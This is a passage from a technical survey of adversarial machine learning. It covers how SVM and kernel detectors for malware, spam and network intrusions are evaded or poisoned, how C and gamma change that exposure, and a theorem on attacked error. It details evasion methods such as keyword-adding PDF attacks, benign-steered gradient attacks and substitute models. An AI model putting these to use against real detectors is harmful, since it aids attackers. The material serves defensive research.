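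In the network intrusion example, the detector was a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, which learns from normal traffic alone and flags anything unlike it. Each packet was represented as a list of 256 byte frequencies. On clean data, setting the hyperparameter γ to 0.5 worked slightly better than setting it to 0.01, but this ranking reversed when the attacker slipped packets into the 20,000 used for training. These packets had the same byte frequencies as real intrusions, but their bytes were shuffled, so they did no harm and raised no suspicion.

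When about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker, the SVM already performed worse with γ = 0.5 than with γ = 0.01. With γ = 0.01, its performance barely fell until that share passed 30%. With a large γ, the SVM forms a separate peak around each training packet, including the attacker's, so it accepts intrusions that look like them. The experiment tested poisoning rather than evasion, and the attacker's packets matched the test intrusions exactly, which is the attacker's best case. It therefore doesn't measure how the two values compare when the attacker alters only the inputs sent after training.

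A third example had no competing settings but shows how misleading a clean error rate can be. An identity check combined a face score with a fingerprint score, using data from 517 people. At a threshold that admitted 90% of genuine users, it admitted 1 impostor in 1,000. With a perfect copy of the victim's face, 10% of impostors got in, and with a perfect copy of the fingerprint, about 70% did. Many people had assumed an impostor would need to fake both. The false acceptance rate rose at least a hundredfold without any change to the system, although Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption.

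### Splitting the attacked error into two parts

These examples show that clean and attacked performance can diverge, but they are not a general account of what separates the two. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) provide one in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. Their inputs are points x with d features, each scaled from 0 to 1. The function η(x) is the probability that an input at x is malicious. The attacker can move any input by a distance of up to r, so r is the attack budget, and r = 0 means clean data.

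The analysis uses two quantities for a classifier f:

- The adversarial excess risk Eᵣ(f) is the probability that some point within r of a random input gets the wrong label, minus the error rate of the Bayes classifier on clean data. At r = 0 it is the clean excess risk E₀(f).
- The boundary susceptibility Bᵣ(f) is the probability that f assigns both labels within distance r of a random input. In other words, it is the share of inputs whose verdict an attacker could flip.

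For every classifier and every distribution,

½ [E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f)] ≤ Eᵣ(f) ≤ E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f)

The proof treats each input x separately. Let Δ = |η(x) − ½|, so that the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability ½ − Δ. The clean excess risk of f at x is 0 if f agrees with the Bayes classifier there and 2Δ if it disagrees.

If f gives the same label everywhere within r of x, the attacker can't change the label. The susceptibility at x is then 0, and the adversarial excess equals the clean excess, so both inequalities hold.

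If f gives both labels within r of x, the attacker can always produce an error, whichever label is correct. The adversarial excess is 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ, and the susceptibility is 1. The sum of clean excess and susceptibility is between 1 and 1 + 2Δ. Since ½ + Δ is at most 1 and is half of 1 + 2Δ, the adversarial excess is at least half the sum and at most the whole sum. Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem.

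Suppose detector A has a clean excess risk of 1% and a susceptibility of 10%, while detector B has a clean excess risk of 1.5% and a susceptibility of 2%. A's adversarial excess risk is between 5.5% and 11%, and B's is between 1.75% and 3.5%. B is certainly better under attack, but a search on clean data would choose A because a clean score contains no information about susceptibility, Bᵣ.

In principle, the unmeasured part can be as large as possible while the clean score is nearly perfect. For example, if one feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a detector could match the Bayes classifier except on 25 intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.04 apart starting at 0.02, where it gives the opposite label. These intervals contain only 0.25% of inputs, so the clean error rises by at most 0.25 percentage points. But every input is within 0.02 of one of them, so an attacker with r = 0.02 can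 cause an error on every input. An SVM with a very large gamma can produce something similar when its decision regions are small islands around individual training files.

Earlier researchers found an exact version of the split, whose second term counts only inputs that f classifies correctly. Bᵣ has the advantage of not depending on the true labels. A defender can therefore estimate Bᵣ from unlabelled traffic, which is usually plentiful, given a reliable way to search for inputs that flip the verdict.

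In the theorem, the attacker can also move benign inputs, but evasion attackers alter only their own files. Under evasion, the error rate is exactly the clean error rate plus the share of all inputs that are malicious, caught when unaltered, and within distance r of a point that the detector passes. Clean validation doesn't measure this share either.

### Validation controls the risk it measures

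Zhang and colleagues also extend the hold-out guarantee to attacked data. Each candidate's score is now the share of held-out samples for which some change of size r or less leads to a wrong label, and the defender keeps the candidate with the lowest score. On average,

Eᵣ(winner) ≤ 2 × Eᵣ(best candidate) + K [log(2N)/p]^((1+α)/(2+α))

where K is a constant. The exponent is the same as in the clean inequality of Maillard and colleagues, so validating under attack needs no more samples, in order of magnitude, than validating on clean data. It does need more computation, because scoring a real detector this way requires a simulated attack on each held-out sample.

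With α = ½ the exponent is 0.6. Doubling the number of candidates from 169 to 338 raises the last term by about 7%, while halving the validation set raises it by about 52%. For a defender with limited data, a finer grid therefore does less harm than a smaller validation set.

At r = 0 the inequality describes clean validation and bounds only E₀, so the winner's Bᵣ could be anything. Validation at other radii has similar limits. If the defender validates at r = 0.04, the winner's attacked error at 0.02 can't be higher than at 0.04, since a smaller budget never does more damage. But another candidate may do much better at 0.02, and the winner's error at 0.08 has no guarantee. A validation score therefore supports claims about the risk it measures, at the radius it uses, and the defender has to choose that radius before the search.

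### How much smoother the classifier should be

The theory also shows in which direction clean tuning goes wrong for at least one kind of classifier, the local polynomial classifier. This classifier divides the input space into cells of width h, called the bandwidth, and fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell. It flags an input when the polynomial's value there is at least one half. A smaller h lets the classifier follow finer detail but leaves fewer samples in each cell, so noise affects the fit more.

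The best bandwidth depends on how smooth η is, which a number β describes. When β = 1, η has a limited slope, so moving an input by h changes its probability of being malicious by at most a constant times h. A smaller β allows more abrupt changes. For a β that is the same in every direction, the rule of Zhang and colleagues is to take h of the order of

the larger of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and r^(1/(β+1))

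The n term is the usual choice for clean data. Ignoring constants, here and in the figures below, it gives h = 0.1 for one feature, β = 1 and n = 1,000. Each cell then holds about 100 samples, so the noise in a cell is about 1/√100 = 0.1, the same size as the detail lost within the cell.

The r term comes from a tradeoff in any classifier. Suppose η rises above one half over a stretch of width h and is below one half on both sides. With β = 1, η can exceed one half by only about h, so a classifier that keeps the same label across the stretch makes extra clean errors of about h × h = h². A classifier that changes its label there needs extra boundaries, and the inputs within r of them become susceptible, which adds a loss of about r. Keeping the same label gives the smaller loss when h² is less than r, or when h is less than √r. For a general β, we compare h^(β+1) with r, which produces the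 rule.

At r = 0.01, √r is 0.1, so the clean bandwidth is still large enough. At r = 0.04, the rule gives 0.2. Ignoring a stretch of width 0.1 would then add about 0.01 to the loss, and following it would add about 0.04. A search on clean data would still favor a bandwidth small enough to follow the stretch, because only the loss from ignoring it affects the clean score.

The r at which the two terms are equal is the transition radius. With one feature and β = 1 it is n^(−2/3), and it shrinks quickly as data accumulate:

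| Samples | Clean bandwidth | Transition radius | Bandwidth for r = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.2 |
| 125,000 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

As the sample grows, clean tuning becomes a worse way to choose the bandwidth for a fixed attack budget. With 1,000 samples, the clean bandwidth is half of what the rule gives for r = 0.04, and with a million samples it is a twentieth. The extra data let the classifier follow finer detail, and near the boundary that detail gives the attacker more places to cross. In the worst case, no amount of data removes the error the attack adds, because even a classifier built from the exact η would have it.

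Features can also differ in smoothness. The clean part of the error depends on the harmonic mean of the features' smoothness, but the attack part depends only on the least smooth feature. With α = ½ and two features that each have smoothness β = 0.5, the clean part scales as n^(−0.25) and the attack part as r^0.5. If the second feature's β rises to 1, the clean part improves to n^(−0.3) and the attack part stays the same. A defender who adds smooth features may therefore see better clean scores without making the detector any harder to attack.

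### The simulation with 400 samples

Zhang and colleagues compared clean and attacked selection directly in a simulation with one feature, 400 samples and

η(x) = ½ + ¼ (2x − 1)|2x − 1|

The ideal boundary is at x = 0.5, but η, the probability that an input is malicious, is almost flat there. It stays between 49% and 51% for x between 0.4 and 0.6, so misplacing the boundary within that range barely affects the clean score.

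A classifier with its only boundary at 0.5 has no clean excess risk, and at r = 0.04 its susceptibility is 8%. A second classifier has boundaries at 0.42, 0.5 and 0.58, and is wrong everywhere between 0.42 and 0.58. Its clean excess risk is 0.07 percentage points, which is too small to detect with a validation set of a few hundred samples. But its susceptibility is 24%, and its adversarial excess risk is about 12%, compared with 4% for the first classifier.

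The researchers selected bandwidths by clean validation and by validation under attack at radius r, and repeated the comparison 100 times at each of 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. As the radius grew, validation under attack had a growing advantage over clean validation in adversarial excess risk, though its clean excess risk also rose modestly at the larger radii. Susceptibility rose sharply with the radius under clean selection and stayed much lower under attacked selection. These results match the theory's predictions, but the researchers designed the simulation to fit the theory's assumptions.

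### The price in clean accuracy

A smoother classifier can be harder to attack, but it makes more errors on clean data. Zhang and colleagues work out the lowest possible adversarial excess risk when the clean excess risk must stay below a limit ε. With one feature, β = 1, α = ½, r = 0.04 and plenty of data, the attack adds about 0.2 to the error when ε = 0.008, 0.13 when ε = 0.027, and 0.1 when ε = 0.064. Raising ε beyond about 0.09 brings no further improvement.

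A defender who insists on the best clean rate may therefore have to give up the best attacked rate. In the paper's example, with the same β, α and single feature, the radius is n^(−1/2). An unrestricted classifier can reduce the adversarial excess risk at the rate n^(−3/8), but one that also keeps the best clean rate can reduce it only at the rate n^(−1/3). The ratio between these rates is n^(1/24), which grows without limit but extremely slowly, reaching about 1.8 at a million samples.

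The gap in this setting can be wider than in that example. It is widest when r is n^(−1/3), or 0.01 at a million samples, where the same theorem gives a ratio of n^(1/12), about 3.2. These figures describe the hardest distributions that the assumptions allow, and on an easier problem one classifier might do well on both counts. The conflict exists, but the theory gives no reason to think it is always large. The result is also proved only for β at most 1 and αβ below 1.

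### How far this carries over to real detectors

The bandwidth results apply only to local polynomial classifiers, and bandwidth is only an analogue of gamma. The RBF kernel is shaped like a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(2γ), so a width of 0.1 corresponds to γ = 50 and a width of 0.2 to γ = 12.5. The rule still can't serve as a formula for gamma, because the theorems don't cover SVMs, where C also affects how closely the boundary follows the data. Only experiments can show how both settings affect evasion of a real detector.

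*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) offers some support from kernel regression, which predicts numbers rather than classes. The paper emphasises that the best configuration for clean data isn't necessarily the best for robustness. Its clean experiments use a default training radius, and its attack experiments add four versions with other fixed radii.

For malware, the theory's least realistic assumption is probably that samples are spread over the whole cube. Real feature vectors leave most of it empty, so an attacker can move a file to a region where the detector had no training examples of either class. The theory also measures changes by straight-line distance, but a PDF attacker adds whole keywords and can't remove any.

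The number of features also matters a great deal. With ten features, β = 1 and a million samples, the clean bandwidth is about 0.32 and the transition radius is 0.1, which is a thousand times the radius with one feature. The radius is larger because this type of classifier needs very coarse cells in ten dimensions. With α = ½, its clean excess risk would be around 0.18, too high for a useful detector, so the larger radius doesn't make detectors with many features safe.

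The paper's only test on real data used 569 breast tumour cases and three features. The new method's error rate, averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.35%, compared with 6.79% for the best of four other robust methods. All five methods were trained for attacks of radius 0.08, so the test included no classifier tuned on clean data for comparison.

### When clean validation is enough

Clean validation is the right method when there is no adversary, or when attackers exist but can't change the features that the detector uses. In both cases, the training data in each fold must predate the test data, and no duplicates may appear in both.

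Clean validation is also enough, up to constant factors, when the budget is below the transition radius. This condition is hard to apply because nobody knows β or the constants for a real detector, but the worked example suggests that the radius can be small. Suppose a detector uses one keyword count from 0 to 50, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding a single keyword moves a file by 0.02, already twice the transition radius for 1,000 samples.

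The split into clean error and susceptibility suggests a more practical check, which is to measure the susceptibility of the detector that wins the clean search. An attack can only raise a candidate's error rate, and it can raise the winner's by at most its susceptibility, Bᵣ. So if the winner actually has the lowest clean error, its attacked error is at most Bᵣ above the lowest attacked error in the grid. With a susceptibility of 0.5%, repeating the search under attack could gain at most half a percentage point. With a susceptibility of 30%, it might gain a lot, or nothing if every other candidate is just as exposed. The check takes only one simulated attack on one trained detector, but the attack has to be strong.

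## How regularisation and kernel width change the effort of evading a support vector machine

For a linear detector, a short formula gives the exact smallest change that evades detection, so the defender doesn't have to simulate an attack. The formula also shows which weights force an attacker to make larger changes, though this depends on how the size of a change is measured. Kernel detectors have no such formula, so how secure they appear depends on how well the attack searches for small changes that evade detection.

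### The smallest change that evades a linear detector

Take the threshold as 0 and let s be the score of a malicious file, so the attacker has to lower the score by s. A change δ to the features alters a linear score by w·δ, wherever the file started. Hölder's inequality limits the size of that effect:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖δ‖_p is the size of the change in the budget's own measure. The other factor, ‖w‖_q, is the dual norm, the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. To bring the score down to the threshold, the attacker therefore needs

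‖δ‖_p ≥ s / ‖w‖_q

and in each of the three usual measures some change reaches this limit exactly. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a file that scores 0.35 above the threshold. One detector has a single weight of 1.0, and the other has ten weights of 0.1.

| Measure of the change | Cheapest evasion | Smallest change | One weight of 1.0 | Ten weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
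| Sum of all changes (1-norm) | Change only the feature with the largest weight | s ÷ largest absolute weight | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Straight-line distance (2-norm) | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | s ÷ root of the summed squared weights | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| Largest single change (infinity-norm) | Change every feature by the same amount | s ÷ sum of absolute weights | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The earlier file that needed seven copies of one keyword to evade detection belongs in the first row.

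If each feature is either present or absent, the attacker can't make 0.35 of a change. One change is enough to evade the detector with one large weight. Evading the detector with ten small weights takes four changes, because three leave the score at 0.05 and the fourth lowers it to −0.05. But if the attacker can shift every feature slightly, the two detectors are equally easy to evade.

The two detectors can give identical scores on clean data. Suppose a malware toolkit leaves ten traces that appear together in every malicious sample and never in a benign one. With b = −0.65, both detectors give every malicious sample 0.35 and every benign sample −0.65, so cross-validation on clean data cannot distinguish between the detectors.

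In this extreme case, training an SVM would produce the ten small weights anyway, because the penalty ½ w·w is 0.05 for them and 0.5 for the single large one. Real features are rarely exact copies, and if one trace is slightly more reliable than the rest, a large C favours shifting weight onto it. A feature-selection step that drops the other nine as redundant leaves only the fragile detector that relies on a single trace.

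### Why evenly spread weights help

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, turned this idea into a training method for linear malware detectors. They define a detector's sensitivity as the drop in score per unit of change when an attacker turns x into x′:

Δf = w·(x − x′) / ‖x − x′‖

Suppose that features are present or absent and that the attacker changes K of them. The score can't drop by more than the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Sorting the absolute weights from largest to smallest as |w₍₁₎|, |w₍₂₎| and so on gives

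Δf ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|

The second step holds because an average can't exceed its largest member. The right-hand side is the dual norm from the first row of the table. The middle expression is tighter because an attacker who has used the largest weight must then use a smaller one. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and a score of 0.85, the attacker needs three changes, because the two largest weights add up to only 0.8. Dividing the score by the largest weight gives 1.7, which rules out one change but not two.

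Multiplying the weights, b and the threshold by the same positive number does not change any verdict, so a fair comparison of weights needs a common scale. Demontis and colleagues scale the absolute weights to sum to 1. With d features, the largest absolute weight then lies between 1/d, when all are equal, and 1, when only one feature has a nonzero weight.

One method adds a lower and an upper limit on each weight to the ordinary SVM problem. The problem stays convex, so training remains efficient. When the limits are tight, most weights end up at one of them. In the Android malware detectors tested, the largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM and 0.5 for the limited one.

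The two limits can differ, which is useful when attackers can add features but not remove them. Such an attacker can exploit only negative weights, which mark features as benign. A defender could restrict those weights tightly and the positive ones less, so that strong evidence of malware still has a large effect on the classification.

A sparse detector, in which most weights are zero, runs faster and is easier to inspect than one with evenly spread weights, but an attacker can often defeat it by changing a few features. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off in spam and malware detection and found a regulariser that can improve both security and sparsity.

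Sparse weights can even be a defence against an attacker limited by the largest change to any single feature (an infinity-norm budget). The effort is then s divided by the sum of absolute weights, and a penalty on that sum tends to set many weights to zero. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) use sparsity in the data against the same kind of attack, putting a sparsifying step in front of a linear classifier and testing it on handwritten digits. Infinity-norm budgets suit images, where tiny changes to every pixel go unnoticed. A malware writer can usually alter one feature as much as necessary, so evenly spread weights matter more for most of the detectors discussed here.

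### What C does to a linear detector

The straight-line distance from the boundary to a training file exactly on the margin is 1/‖w‖₂. Raising C shrinks that distance, which should make evasion easier. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured the effect on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and they measured the effort of an attack as the sum of all pixel changes.

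Researchers trained linear SVMs on three pairs of digits. For each pair, they altered examples of each digit to get them classified as the other, and every attack succeeded. When they raised C from 1,000 to 5,000, the average change needed to evade the SVM fell by between 6% and 21%, while accuracy on clean data moved by at most 0.7 percentage points.

With all ten digits, raising C from 1,000 to 20,000 increased clean accuracy from 89.0% to 91.4% but reduced the average change needed to evade the classifier from 28.5 to 18.7. A second pair of models, trained on different images, gave nearly the same result. A search on clean accuracy would therefore choose the larger C, even though evading that classifier takes about a third less change.

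### Regularisation as protection against a particular disturbance

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that a regularised SVM already is a robust classifier, although the disturbance it guards against differs from an evasion attack. Imagine an opponent who can move the training samples, as long as the sizes of all the moves add up to no more than c. Training against the worst such disturbance means solving

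min over w, b of [ max over Σ‖δᵢ‖* ≤ c of Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b), 0) ]

The inner sum is the total slack after the opponent has moved each sample by δᵢ, and ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm used for the weights. If no flat boundary separates the two classes in the training data, this problem is equivalent to

min over w, b of [ c‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0) ]

which is an SVM with regularisation strength c.

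The proof needs two observations. Moving sample i by δᵢ raises its slack by at most ‖w‖ ‖δᵢ‖*, so all the moves together add at most c‖w‖. Because the classes overlap, at least one sample lies on the wrong side of the boundary, where any movement in the worst direction adds to the slack. An opponent who uses all of c on that sample adds exactly c‖w‖. The worst disturbance therefore adds the same amount as the regularisation term.

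The usual SVM penalises ½ w·w instead of c‖w‖. Comparing the conditions for a minimum shows that the two forms have the same solutions when c = ‖w‖₂/C, where w is the trained weight vector. An SVM trained with C = 1 whose weight vector has length 5 is therefore also the best classifier against a total disturbance of 5.

That total covers the whole training set, so the opponent could move one file by 5, or 500 files by 0.01 each. By comparison, an evasion attacker who can move each of 250 malicious files by 5 can move them by 1,250 in total.

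Xu and colleagues chose a shared total because they consider earlier methods far too cautious. Those methods let every sample move by the full amount at once, which can correspond to a regularisation strength of c times the number of training samples. The objection is reasonable for random noise, which seldom pushes every sample in its worst direction. But an evasion attacker pushes every malicious file that way, so the earlier methods' assumption is closer to this threat.

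The norm used in the penalty may also not match the attack. Penalising the 2-norm of the weights guards against disturbances measured in straight-line distance, which tend to be spread over many features. If the attacker changes only a few features, the matching penalty is on the largest absolute weight. Demontis and colleagues cite this result to support their limits on individual weights, which they derived from the sensitivity bound.

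Rescaling the features also changes the assumed disturbance. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation amounts to assuming that an opponent can make only small changes to features that vary little among the collected files. That may be a sensible model of noise, but it doesn't measure how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. A keyword that hardly varies in the collection may be among the easiest to add.

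Choosing C by validation on clean data in effect matches c to the natural variation between clean samples. Xu and colleagues use the same idea to prove that regularised SVMs generalise. They treat test samples as slightly moved copies of training samples, and show that with enough data almost every test sample can be paired with a training sample of the same class within any fixed distance. As the amount of data grows, the natural disturbance per sample shrinks, so the setting that does best on clean data probably guards against smaller disturbances, but the attacker's budget stays the same, as in the bandwidth example.

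They also suggest ways to set c without cross-validation. A defender who can put probabilities on the total disturbance could set c to its expected value, or to a value it will rarely exceed. Both options can include an estimate of what attackers will do. They also suggest splitting the training samples in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, but this measures only natural variation, so it has the same limitation as clean validation.

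### Gamma and the limits of the kernel guarantee

The equivalence holds only partly for kernels. An RBF kernel can always separate the training samples, so c‖w‖ becomes an upper limit on the damage instead of its exact value. The disturbance also takes place in the kernel's space, where two files a distance r apart in the original features are √(2 − 2 exp(−γr²)) apart. Their scores can differ by at most ‖w‖ times their distance in the kernel's space.

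Rearranging the expression gives a minimum effort for evasion. If a file's score is 0.35 times ‖w‖, the attacker must move it by at least √(0.063/γ). This minimum is 2.5 for γ = 0.01 and 0.25 for γ = 1, so a larger γ weakens the guarantee if nothing else changes. However, ‖w‖ also changes with γ, and the true effort may be well above the minimum. Finding the true effort requires running an attack, and γ affects how well the usual attack works.

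That attack follows the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For the RBF kernel it is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

Moving a file against the gradient of the detector's score takes it away from nearby malicious support vectors and towards nearby benign ones. Biggio and colleagues' attack takes a small step in this direction, pulls the file back if it has exceeded the limit on changes, and repeats until the score stops falling. When the features are keyword counts, each step adds the permitted keyword that best matches this direction.

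Gamma appears twice in the gradient. The factor 2γ makes the slope steeper close to a support vector, and the exponential flattens it further away. For one support vector at distance 2 with αᵢ = 1, the slope is 0.038 when γ is 0.01, 0.27 when γ is 0.1, 0.073 when γ is 1 and about 10⁻¹⁶ when γ is 10. With γ at 10, no small step noticeably changes the score of a file at that distance from every support vector, so the attack stops, even if an evading file exists a little further on.

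### Which class the boundary encloses

On the plateau, the verdict depends on b, so b largely determines which class the boundary encloses, while gamma controls how tightly it encloses that class. If b is above the threshold, the detector flags anything unlike its training data and passes only files close to known benign ones, so the attacker has to imitate a benign file. If b is below the threshold, the detector flags only files close to known malware, and the attacker only has to make a file sufficiently unlike those.

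A defender can check this after training by comparing b with the threshold. Validation on clean data barely tests it, because few held-out samples fall in the empty regions.

Biggio and colleagues recommend drawing a tight boundary around the benign class, for example by penalising a detector that classifies empty regions of feature space as benign. Malicious files still have to carry a working exploit, which may stop them from imitating benign files closely enough to fall inside the boundary. A tighter boundary will probably cause more false positives, since unusual benign documents also fall outside it. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues add that if attackers can still imitate benign files exactly, the problem is the choice of features.

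### Sweeping gamma while attacking

Han and Rubinstein varied gamma over a wide range and attacked each resulting classifier, counting an attack as successful if it changed the verdict within 30 steps. These are their results for telling the digits 1 and 2 apart:

| γ | Clean accuracy (%) | Success in making a 1 pass as a 2 (%) | Success in making a 2 pass as a 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4 | 100 | 94.1 |
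| 0.05 | 99.5 | 100 | 17.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.8 | 90.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.125 | 99.5 | 36.3 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 98.6 | 1.5 | 12.9 |

C was 50,000 in every row except the last, where it was 10, but they found that C affected the success rate much less than gamma did. Clean accuracy is highest at γ = 0.1, where the attack succeeds on 90.1% of the 1s. A slightly larger gamma lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and reduces the attack's success rate to 36.3%. The success rates for the two directions of attack also change at different values of gamma, so a defender concerned with only one direction, as in malware detection, can't rely on an average of the two.

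The spam results show a more gradual change. The dataset had 4,601 emails, 3,000 of them for training, with 57 features each. Accuracy peaked at 92.9% for γ between 1 and 10, where about 40% of attacks on spam succeeded. At γ = 100, accuracy fell to 91.4% and the attack success rate fell to 13.3%.

Han and Rubinstein explain these drops in success rate by the gaps between support vectors of opposite classes. When a gap is wide compared with the kernel width, the attack gets stuck inside it. They measured the share of support vectors with an opposite-class neighbour within 2/√γ, and it tended to fall along with the success rate. A defender could compute this share without running an attack, but it predicts whether this particular attack will stall, not whether evading inputs exist.

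Their second attack shows how large that difference can be. With ten digit classes and γ = 0.5, following the gradient of the top score succeeded only about 24% of the time. The second attack followed the gradient of the ratio between the top two class scores, which lowers the leading class relative to the runner-up. It succeeded on every image tested, with an average change of about 18, and did so at every γ they tried from 0.01 to 10.

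Under the same attack, evading linear SVMs with C = 1,000 took an average change of 19 to 21. The kernel classifiers had resisted three-quarters of the first attacks, but evading them took slightly smaller changes than evading the linear ones. They had appeared strong because gradient masking kept most of the first attacks from finding evading images that were close enough to reach.

The ratio attack doesn't work with two classes, because each score is the negative of the other and their ratio never changes. Han and Rubinstein therefore couldn't use it to recheck the table above or the spam results. It was also less effective on a second set of digits, from US postal envelopes, though it still succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the plain attack. The runner-up score on those digits was always negative, and in that case lowering the ratio doesn't necessarily bring the two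 classes closer. So a large gamma may give real protection in certain cases, but a stalled gradient attack isn't evidence that it does.

### The PDF malware experiment

Biggio and colleagues ran their PDF experiment on a two-class detector and included a stronger attack that works on it. They collected 500 malicious PDFs from a public malware archive and 500 benign ones from the web. They randomly split these into 500 training and 500 test files, repeated this five times, and averaged the results. They capped every keyword count at 100 so that a few extreme files wouldn't dominate.

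The attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit of 50, and the researchers measured misses at a 0.5% false positive rate. Each test set held about 250 benign files, so that rate corresponds to roughly one false alarm. This makes the broad differences between detectors more reliable than the exact height of any curve.

With perfect knowledge, the attacker almost always evaded the linear detector after adding 5 to 10 keywords. The value of C made no visible difference. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most helpful weight until its count reached the cap, and only then moved on to another. In most cases that keyword was /Linearized. With a cap of 100 and a budget of 50, repeating one keyword was often enough for the whole attack.

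The defender chooses the cap. Lowering it to 1 would turn the counts into present-or-absent features and force the attacker to use a different keyword for each change. The effort would then depend on the sum of the largest helpful weights, not just the largest one. The researchers didn't test this, and a lower cap would also discard information that might help on clean files.

The RBF detector, with C = 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1, was harder to evade than the linear one under the same attack. Both values of γ gave similar results, and setting C to 0.1 or 100 made no significant difference. From these results alone, a defender might have concluded that the kernel provided real protection.

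The researchers then changed what the attack minimised. Alongside the score, they added a term that rewards closeness to known benign files:

g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over benign files that the attacker has collected, and k shrinks as the distance to each one grows. The researchers used at most the 50 nearest benign files, with h = 10 and λ = 500. Where the detector's score is flat, this extra term still has a slope, which pulls the malicious file towards a region where the score is usually low.

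Against the RBF detector with γ = 1, the steered attack with perfect knowledge succeeded significantly more often than the plain one, because the plain attack stopped at points the detector still flagged. Against the linear detector, steering made the attack worse, because the plain gradient already pointed along the best route and the extra term pushed the file off it. Since the stronger attack depends on the setting, a fair comparison has to score each setting by the best attack found for it.

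An attacker steering a malicious file toward benign ones also can't remove keywords. If the file already contains far more of some keyword than benign files do, that difference limits how close adding other keywords can bring it to them. The true effort of evading the RBF detector might therefore still be higher than for the linear one, but the experiment can't show by how much.

With the plain attack, an attacker with limited knowledge evaded the detector only slightly less often than one with perfect knowledge. This attacker had 100 files labelled by the real detector and used them to train a substitute with C = 100 and, for the RBF kernel, γ = 0.1. Keeping C and γ secret would therefore have protected the detector very little. Steering didn't significantly improve the limited-knowledge attack on the RBF detector.

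Biggio and colleagues conclude in the chapter that their analysis offers some hints for tuning gamma, but the evidence for any particular value is thin. They ran the steered attack on only one gamma, so the experiment can't show whether 0.1 or 1 is safer against it. But it shows that a defender who compared gammas using only the plain attack could easily choose the one whose weaknesses that attack is least likely to reveal.

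### Kernel settings under poisoning and privacy attacks

The chapter also covers attacks on the training data and attempts to recover private information from a trained SVM. The main poisoning experiment used a linear SVM with C = 1, trained on 100 images of two digits. A single well-chosen poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Those were the best results of five attempts. In repeated runs without that selection, the attacker needed to control 4–6% of the training data to do the same damage.

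The chapter tests the RBF kernel only in a small two-dimensional example, with γ = 0.5. With the linear kernel, the damage kept growing as the poisoned point moved outwards, so the researchers had to confine the point to a box. With the RBF kernel, the damage peaked at a finite distance. The chapter suggests that bounded kernels such as the RBF limit the influence of any one training sample. Since the kernel never exceeds 1 and no αᵢ exceeds C, a poisoned file can directly add at most C to any score. The chapter doesn't vary γ under poisoning. The intrusion detector from the previous section is more informative about the effect of γ, since it did much better with γ = 0.01 than with γ = 0.5.

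For privacy, the chapter's defence is to add random noise to the trained weights, so that nobody can work out from them what any single training sample contained. The scale of the noise is

4Cκ√F / β

where F is the number of dimensions in the kernel's space, κ is the greatest length of a sample in that space, and a smaller β means stricter privacy. Doubling C doubles the noise, because an SVM that fits its training data more closely reveals more about each sample. For the RBF kernel, κ is 1 whatever the value of gamma. The kernel's space has infinitely many dimensions, so the method replaces it with a random approximation that has finitely many. The chapter gives no experiment on how gamma affects the accuracy that remains after adding the noise.

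## How training settings change the robustness of neural networks

For a given C and gamma, any correct training algorithm produces essentially the same support vector machine, because the problem has one best solution. A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which multiplies the signal by a matrix of weights. Here, by contrast, many combinations of weights fit the training data equally well. The training procedure determines which combination the defender gets, so settings that seem to affect only training speed can also change how easily an attacker evades the network. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation because it happens without any penalty in the training objective.

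### Four settings in one update rule

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step it takes a random batch of B training samples, computes the average gradient of their loss (the error that training tries to reduce) with respect to the weights θ, and updates the weights:

g = average gradient + λθ

v ← μv + g

θ ← θ − ηv

The learning rate η sets the step size. Weight decay λ is the explicit part of the regularisation and pulls every weight towards zero, much as a small C does in a support vector machine. Momentum μ carries over part of the previous steps, so under a steady gradient it multiplies the step by 1/(1 − μ), which is ten when μ is 0.9. A smaller batch makes each gradient noisier.

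A one-dimensional example shows why the learning rate η affects where training ends. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately ½aθ², where a is the curvature and θ is the weight measured from the minimum. The gradient is aθ, so a step without momentum changes θ to (1 − ηa)θ. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than before. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.0001 therefore raises the maximum curvature at which the weight can settle from 20 to 20,000.

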